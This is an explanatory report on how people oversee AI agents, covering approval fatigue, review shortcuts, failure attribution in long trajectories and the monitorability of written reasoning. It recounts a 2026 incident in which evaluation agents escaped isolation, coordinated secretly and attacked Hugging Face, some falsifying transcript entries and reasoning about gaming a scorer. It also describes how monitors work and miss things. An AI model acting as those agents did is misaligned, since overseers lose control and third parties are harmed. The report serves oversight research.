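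The same paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approval off, and in 31, the prompt lacked useful information, with some overlap. The reports show that fatigue and missing information are separate problems, but because they cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

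*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users write in advance with approval of each action and with automated review, in an experiment where 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

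Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tool that stops asking about frequently approved actions may therefore give the agent more freedom because the user was tired.

### What developers check and what they can't see

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar spoke to each for about an hour and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft. The researchers relied on the developers' accounts and did not watch them work.

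The developers supervised the agent mostly before it started, by setting limits and drafting a plan with it, and after it finished. They rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning without being prompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers think the developers watched so little partly because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. People who give agents longer tasks might watch more, or they might overlook more problems because they don't watch.

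These developers were still supervising, but most of them were not standing by to intervene, which doesn't quite fit either reading of Anthropic's data. The follow-up study of Claude Code suggests a similar pattern. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Supervising an agent after it has done the work depends on how well people review that work, and the developers described four shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, the agent's summary and its stated reasons for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt more confident if two different agents gave similar answers.

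All of these save time, but any of them can fail. The invoice agent followed its plan exactly and still paid the suspicious invoice, because the plan didn't mention changed bank accounts. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and sometimes the agent had written the tests. Two agents may agree because they make the same mistake. One developer released a feature written in the programming language Go after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit", but they had not known Go a month earlier and were poorly placed to judge the code.

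The developers used shortcuts only for some work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Checking riskier work more closely is sensible, as long as people can tell in advance which work is risky.

They couldn't find out some of what they wanted to know. One didn't know which model they were using, because another team had set up the agent. Others were unsure what happened to the data they gave it, including data about customers. Another estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded so confident that nobody could tell when. Code they hadn't written was hard to follow even when they could read all of it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a small change such as altering a font size. A year later, Salerno and colleagues similarly found that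 practitioners mostly understood what they could observe and review, but were less sure about the agent's decisions and its use of data.

Interviews can't show whether people do what they say. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers talked through what they were doing, and afterwards each drew a diagram of how they supervised their agents. They distinguished monitoring, when they read the agent's reasoning or followed its changes, from waiting, when they did something else. Some planned the next task while they waited, and one watched YouTube. Another would read for a while, leave, and stop the agent if something seemed "really off" when they returned, so they intervened only if they happened to look at the right moment.

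Park and colleagues also studied 102 discussions among developers on Reddit. In the 30 they analysed first, 366 of the 1,114 excerpts about supervision concerned reviewing finished work, and 73 concerned monitoring. This pattern agrees with the interviews, though people may find review more interesting to discuss. Some developers wrote that a good plan let them leave agents running for days.

Other research raises doubts about how thoroughly people review AI-written code. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The developers' behaviour also differed from their stated intentions. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that proposed changes to shared code received fewer comments and reviews, and went through faster, when an AI system had helped to write them. Those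 changes may have been simpler, so the finding doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make the people overseeing them worse at oversight ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This position paper draws on existing research and reports no new measurements. Much of its evidence about agent users comes from the developer study, which Passi also co-wrote.

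On one account, someone has to supervise an agent while it works, because nobody can test in advance everything a flexible system might do, and checking the final result misses some errors. The supervisor is usually the user, who wants the job finished. The agent produces more plans, reasoning and tool calls than the user can follow, so the user relies on habit and shortcuts. Doing less of the work also weakens the skills the user needs to spot mistakes. Developers may then train the agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to supervise.

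The support for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Main evidence | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Agents give people too much to check | Interviews and personal accounts | Users of agents |
| Relying on AI weakens skills | An observational study of colonoscopy; brain recordings during essay writing | Doctors and writers who used AI assistance |
| People out of practice supervise badly | Experiments on overreliance and on boredom | Users of chatbots, decision aids and older automation |
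| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users | Nobody in this situation |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn and that most turns take less than a minute. At 250 words a minute, a person would need nearly ten minutes to read 2,400 words. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the performance of people approving an agent's actions also declined within a single session. A break might have reversed the decline, so it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

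Applying the second step to people who supervise agents is an extrapolation. A doctor who lets software point out abnormalities gets less practice at finding them, and Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose practice too. A developer who reviews an agent's code may lose practice at writing code but gain practice at reading it. The brain recordings show differences while people were using a language model, but do not show that the differences lasted.

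Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". It would arise only if developers treated approvals as proof of good work without checking the work some other way.

They also answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Searching does differ from acting, but the evidence they give that people are struggling includes a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. The developers in the interviews had adapted, partly by taking shortcuts that made their reviews less thorough.

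Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but think that tools and explanations won't solve the problem unless employers also deal with fatigue and with overseers who lack the right skills. They argue that explanations help only people who have the attention to read them, and can increase misplaced trust. Army aviators did worse with fuller display support, which supports this argument.

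Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, that laws require human oversight now, and that a common training method relies on ratings from the same people whose judgement may be getting worse.

Nobody has yet tested their central claim directly. Researchers could test it by following two groups of developers for a year, one supervising agents and the other writing code by hand, and regularly asking both to find planted errors without help. If the supervisors did worse only at the end of long sessions, the cause would be fatigue, and breaks might be enough to fix it. If they still did worse after a week's holiday, they would have lost some of the skill.

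## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

People who didn't watch an agent work can read its stored trajectory to find out what it did. If the run went wrong, they also want to know why, and they often can't learn this even from a complete record.

### A payment that looked correct

Suppose the company has installed the overnight check on bank details. A month later, a supplier complains that 9,400 euros never arrived. The agent had paid the invoice on time but to the wrong account, and the check had not stopped the payment. The manager opens the trajectory, which has 600 steps.

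Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and at step 31 it updates the account number in the supplier's record. At step 412, it pays that account. An investigator who starts with the payment finds nothing wrong with it, because the amount matches the order, the goods arrived, and the account number is the one on file. She has to go back to step 31 to discover that the agent put that number on file itself. At the time, that step looked like a routine update, and it did no harm until the payment.

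An explanation of the payment alone would have misled her. If she had changed one fact at a time and rerun the payment step, she would have learned that the agent paid because the account numbers matched, which is true but unhelpful. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), finds the same problem with most existing methods of explaining AI. Researchers built them for systems that turn one input into one output, so they explain isolated steps but don't trace responsibility across a whole run.

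The agent may not have had the email in its context when it paid. If its software compacted the history around step 200, as Codex does with long histories, the agent was working from a summary that might have contained only a note that the supplier's details were up to date.

Dividing the work among several agents makes mistakes harder to trace. Suppose one agent keeps the supplier records and another makes the payments. The record-keeping agent updates a supplier's account number after receiving a plausible email, and the paying agent uses the number on file, as it should. The paying agent treats the number as verified, but nobody has verified it. The manager could read either agent's log in full without seeing this.

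Some causes may not be in any log. Perhaps in March someone in the IT department gave the agent permission to edit supplier records so that it could correct addresses. The manager never told the agent that a change of bank requires a phone call. The model may also have learned in training that finishing a batch earns more reward than stopping to ask. The trajectory is consistent with all of these causes, and they require different remedies.

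One way to decide which step caused the failure is to ask how much difference it would have made to get that step right:

effect of step *k* = P(success if someone corrects step *k*) − P(success if step *k* stays as it was)

where P is the probability that the run succeeds when the agent continues from that point. For step 31 the effect is close to 1. But it is also close to 1 for step 412, if the correct action there was to phone the supplier. An investigator could settle the tie by choosing the earliest such step, though the company might care more about the last moment at which anyone could have stopped the money. Estimating the probabilities is also a lot of work. A language model doesn't always respond in the same way, so someone would have to restart the agent many times from the same step, with copies of the mailbox and the supplier records and a bank that moves no real money.

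### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Since few people have time to read 600 steps, researchers have tested whether language models can find the failure for them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and the researchers then tried three automated methods. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then among the leading reasoning models, weren't accurate enough to be useful in practice.

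How bad these scores are depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing would pick the right agent out of four 25% of the time, but the right step out of 50 only 2% of the time. A method that finds the right step in 14.2% of cases may therefore be far better than chance, but a manager who relied on it would still look at the wrong step about six times out of seven.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can find errors in agents' logs. People first annotated 148 long logs from established tests of agents, using a list of the kinds of error that agents make. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding those errors. Deshpande and colleagues think agents are harder to debug than ordinary software because errors can arise from how the tools' output and the model's reasoning interact.

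Both tests treat people's judgements as the correct answers, so they measure whether software's answers match the annotators'. Annotators could reasonably disagree about a case like the invoice.

These overall scores don't show whether accuracy falls as trajectories get longer, because each score averages over logs of different lengths. There is good reason to expect a fall, since a longer log contains more steps to choose from and the decisive one may be further from the visible failure. But agents also tend to run for longer on harder tasks, so a fair test would compare short and long logs from tasks of similar difficulty.

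The models in both tests are well over a year old, and newer ones can read much longer texts. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a more recent approach, in which several agents divide the work of condensing each trace into a shorter structured form, looking for problems and their causes, and writing a report that can cover many runs. According to its evaluation, the reports are high-quality and useful to engineers. But writing a useful report is different from identifying the right step, and a summary that drops routine-looking actions might well drop step 31. *TraceSIR* also notes that its results depend on the underlying language model, particularly for complex code and specialised subjects, and that its reporting method assumes a moderate number of runs.

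The most informative evidence about a newer model comes from a real investigation in which three people had to use the model to work out what more than a thousand agents had done.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Some of them found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its internal systems.

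OpenAI found out on 20 July. The company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these evaluations, according to the technology news site Diario TI. The Decoder reports that people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters the company often runs several evaluations at once, generating so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

But some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals the company missed or failed to act on. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

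| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
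| 5 July | After agents overloaded the shared service, responders found unauthorised administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The responders in June had found the message board and could have stopped the run, but they did not understand what the messages meant. Such understanding is part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. OpenAI says that at the time of the rebuild, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know that the board existed or how significant the messages were. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

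Even the alert on 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the attack. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. The connection emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials from its own investigation, in which OpenAI's name had also turned up. The two companies needed each other's records to see that they were investigating the same incident.

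### What the records showed

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 100 hours to read two million tokens.

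The investigators could follow events closely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They identified the agent that had started the main board to ask for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the next two days, some agents became coordinators and gave others work. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined in.

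The agents' written reasoning showed their motives, which a list of actions could not have done. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers that ExploitGym asked for. They didn't use it because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to think that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents were putting enormous effort into a problem that did not exist. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

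Someone who saw only the agents' actions would probably have concluded that they were stealing answers, which is roughly how OpenAI's own report describes their aim. METR's evidence for its reading is good but not decisive. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but METR says the two were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The results also depend on the assumption that what the agents wrote reflects what drove them.

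The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and at least one other refused to take part. An attentive reader of a single transcript could have found an agent writing about an unauthorised message board, or about access it wasn't supposed to have, but nobody was reading the transcripts in July. This counts against a common description of the incident. Chetan Arora of Monash University, for example, told The Indian Express that no individual agent looked suspicious and that the danger became visible only in the group as a whole. He is right about the scale of the coordination, which was visible only in the group.

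### Causes outside the transcripts

OpenAI could identify some causes only by comparing many runs. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and many of these may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this unsolved group. A single transcript might show an agent giving up on a task and looking for a way round it, but not that these unsolved tasks were causing the whole episode.

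OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it allowed them to work. The finding is directly relevant to autonomy because the company set those limits itself. But a longer run may just give an agent more chances to find the board, and the finding doesn't show that the agents' reasoning became harder to follow.

Training, which took place weeks or months before the transcripts begin, is another part of the explanation. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that the main model had sometimes received rewards for exploiting its environment. The model had also been trained to work with other agents through an official tool, and in rare cases had learned to improvise its own channels. During one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more frequent. OpenAI believes this made the model more likely to use a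 message board in July. The explanation is plausible but rests on a pattern in the records. To test it, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved differently.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI left that question out. A full investigation would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

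### What nobody could establish

METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those times. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

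Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, so it can't say what those agents would have done next or whether they would have found a way to cheat that satisfied them.

The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way to test an explanation. They could not, for example, restart an agent with a correct belief about the scorer and see whether it still joined the attack, so their account of the causes depends on reading what the agents wrote.

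Other AI agents did most of that reading. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model than those in the two tests of failure attribution, and spent about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left out a large part of the data when it drew a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been acting deceptively.

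GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but three people could not have read the material in the time they had.

People made mistakes too. The investigators first thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that had organised much of the work. Although they had every message in which the name appeared, they had lacked the context to understand it.

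This reconstruction can also be very expensive. After further incidents in the autumn, OpenAI began reviewing 50 petabytes of data to find out what else its agents had done. The Indian Express puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

### Detection in time

Stopping an agent takes much less information than explaining what it did. A program that flagged every change to a supplier's bank details would have caught step 31 without establishing whether the email was fraudulent, why the agent believed it, or who had given the agent permission to edit the records. The flag would have had to come before step 412, but the manager could have answered those questions even a month later, with the money still in the company's account.

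After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its live monitoring. The system Diario TI describes starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more as suspicion grows. Small programs look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that raises concerns, an investigating agent can go through the whole history and run code, and for sensitive work the system also compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Some of the reconstruction therefore happens in the later stages, while the agent is still running.

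On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the results of replaying the recorded activity from July through the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came eight days after the breach began.

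The replay shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an early warning. It is much weaker evidence that the monitors would have caught the incident if they had been running in July. OpenAI was testing its own system after it had spent three months studying this behaviour and had deliberately made its reviews better at recognising it. The monitors would not have that advantage with an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI is still assessing whether the first stage recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5% of the activity that this stage clears to the next stage. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

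The timing is also unclear, because more than one moment could count as the escape. In OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour later would have left three days to act, which "more than 30 hours" would be an odd way to describe. The figure fits better with the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its test environment and then got round the network controls. If that is the moment OpenAI means, the agents had already been exchanging messages for more than a day when the alert came.

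A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. The responders in June received one and let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. How well this works will depend partly on how many false alarms staff get, since alerts can cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

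An incident in September is better evidence, because the monitors were working live and nobody knew beforehand what they should find. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. This is a single case that the company chose to publish. Such an account would leave out anything the monitors missed, unless someone had found it another way.

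## Written reasoning as a window on what an agent is doing

The monitors in OpenAI's replay could detect the July attack early partly because the agents had written out their reasoning. Developers train models to reason in text because it improves their performance on hard tasks, and the readable record is largely a side effect. If harder tasks make a model write more, a more autonomous agent could leave better evidence of its reasons than a simpler one.

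### Why models reason in text

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer does calculations and passes its results to the next. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results move only up the stack during each pass. At the top, the model outputs a token, which becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass. Writing is therefore the only way to get a result from the late layers back to the early ones.

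A transformer can do a huge number of calculations side by side in one pass, but only a limited number one after another. That is enough for a sum, because different layers and positions can add up different parts at once. Following a ball under shuffled cups is much harder to divide up, because where the ball goes next depends on where it is now.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logical operations can. Without the steps, it can solve only a narrow class of problems that suit parallel calculation. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. The models could do modular addition, which works like adding hours on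 a clock, without writing anything. The other three tasks were more sequential, and one was much like following the cups. On these, the models needed many layers or failed altogether when they wrote nothing, but a few layers were enough when they wrote out the steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the number of steps matters too. A chain of thought adds little computational power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of a thousand words, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand. These theorems describe what a transformer can compute, and some assume unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. They don't guarantee that a trained model will write anything a person can follow.

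Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, try to measure how much a model can do without writing. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of basic operations it can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that run side by side count once, so adding four numbers has a depth of two: the model adds two pairs at the same time, then adds the results. For the largest version of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the depth is at most

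11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to a total of more than 11,000. An agent that has been working for hours, with a long history to read, can therefore do hardly more silent reasoning in one pass than it could at the start. If it needs a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write some of it down.

Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing tokens and lists of numbers from one revision to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculate that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot read what passes between revisions, and 1.1 times if they can. They found that replacing the numbers with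 a few likely tokens for each position did not make the model perform worse, which supports the lower figure.

### Reasoning that has to be written

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, discusses what written reasoning means for oversight. It argues that current models have an "externalized reasoning property": for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes.

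The need for working memory comes from the design of the transformer, while the readability of the reasoning comes from training, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their usual senses. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a model could reason in tokens without the text staying legible or faithful.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write from reasoning that it only tends to write. Suppose the invoice agent has to match a bill in Swiss francs with two partial deliveries and a credit note. It probably can't do this in one pass, so some of the calculation has to appear in its chain of thought. Accepting a new account number because an email looks genuine is much easier. The agent may well write that the supplier has changed banks, but only from habit, and a change in training that removed the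 habit would not make the agent worse at its job.

Habit has still helped people supervise agents. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that obeys instructions planted on a web page and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." They don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from habit and how much from necessity.

Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning, it need not write out all of it. The invoice agent could produce a long and accurate reconciliation without revealing that it favours one supplier. Korbak and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. Once the invoice agent has access to the bank, sending 9,400 euros to the wrong account takes no more reasoning than sending 94. This is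 one way in which autonomy does make written reasoning less useful.

Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer or act, improved the evidence in another way. Older models also reasoned in text when asked, but that text was part of the output, and training pushed all output towards looking helpful and harmless. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final result, without rewarding or penalising its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

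In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a cue in the prompt and looked at cases in which it influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They note that this is only one aspect of faithfulness.

### The hint experiments

Faithfulness and monitorability are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent writes, "The email looks genuine, so I'll update the account number," but would have updated the number whatever the email looked like. The stated reason is unfaithful, but a monitor that watches for changes to bank details could still use the sentence. Many researchers go further and treat chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought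 treated them this way, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

The best-known evidence against taking a model's written reasoning at face value comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others. They gave models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, with and without a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included attributing the answer to an expert and putting it in data attached to the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

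These models are now old, and the rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% here and 59% with Chua and Evans's cues. The experiment still showed that a model can leave something that changed its answer out of its written reasoning. But a model can take an answer from a hint in one pass, so the experiment measures what models tend to write and doesn't test whether they can hide reasoning that they need to write.

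*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint is not the same as being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that everything a model computes could be written as a neat step-by-step story. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis also leaves things out. However, an omission matters more if the missing item changed the answer.

Some researchers have tested models without hints, by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changes. They found that models rely on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others,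 but not entirely.

### METR's reply

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined whether chains of thought contain enough information to monitor models in practice. In the hint experiments, a model can also get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so METR first ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions that the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the model had used them on those 16 questions and hidden it. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, but METR thinks the correction may miss cases in which a model rules out one or two answers before it guesses.

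METR therefore used difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model failed ten times out of ten. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complicated. One, disguised as a programmer's note, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve the clues without writing anything first.

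The results depended on what counts as faithful. On a strict definition, the model must acknowledge that it used the clue, and the three models METR tested did not do this reliably even when the clue was complicated. On a relaxed definition, the model only has to write out the main steps from the clue to the answer. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

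METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problems and the models' reasoning, without the clues, and asked it to identify which runs had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of them and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Even for the trivial clues, it caught about 99%. So a monitor could usually detect clue use even when the reasoning was unfaithful by the strict definition.

This is strong evidence for the argument from necessity, but the detector's figures probably overstate how well it works. The problems were too hard for the model in the runs with clues but sometimes solvable in the runs without them, and the detector might have picked up on that difference. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them pay attention, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR calls clue use a strained proxy for dangerous behaviour, and warns that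 simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's ethnicity affect a judgement of their CV, may leave no trace in the reasoning.

False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour and a monitor is as accurate as METR's detector. It would catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 380 runs that involve no misbehaviour. Someone would have to review about 39 alerts for each real case.

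### Newer models, wider differences

The largest recent repetition of Anthropic's experiment, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, using the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a successor to R1. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

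Acknowledgment rates also varied by the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% across the models for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody and 35.5% for hints that invited it to be consistent. Young cites an earlier study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supervisor may care most about the harmful hints, but an agent that silently accepts helpful information will also silently accept false information that looks helpful, such as the email about the supplier's new bank account.

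These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 answers with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints that invited agreement, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who see only an agent's final message, or a short summary of its reasoning like the one Codex shows, may miss most of the useful evidence.

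### Scoring monitorability

Hint experiments measure faithfulness, but a supervisor needs to know how well monitoring works. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Melody Guan and others, proposed three types of test for this. The table gives an equivalent of each for the invoice agent.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to find in the reasoning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
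| Intervention | Evidence that a change to the input or surroundings influenced the model | Researchers add an email about a new bank account and see whether the monitor can tell that it affected the payment |
| Process | Evidence of a valid route to a correct answer | The agent matches a complicated bill correctly, and the monitor looks for the steps it took |
| Outcome property | Signs of a property that researchers have established from the result | Researchers know that the agent paid twice, and the monitor has to detect it |

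For the third type, OpenAI also used programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Any model that appeared to succeed must have cheated, so the researchers could check whether the monitor detected it. They compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Engels and colleagues report that, on tests like these, monitors with access to the reasoning do far better than those without it.

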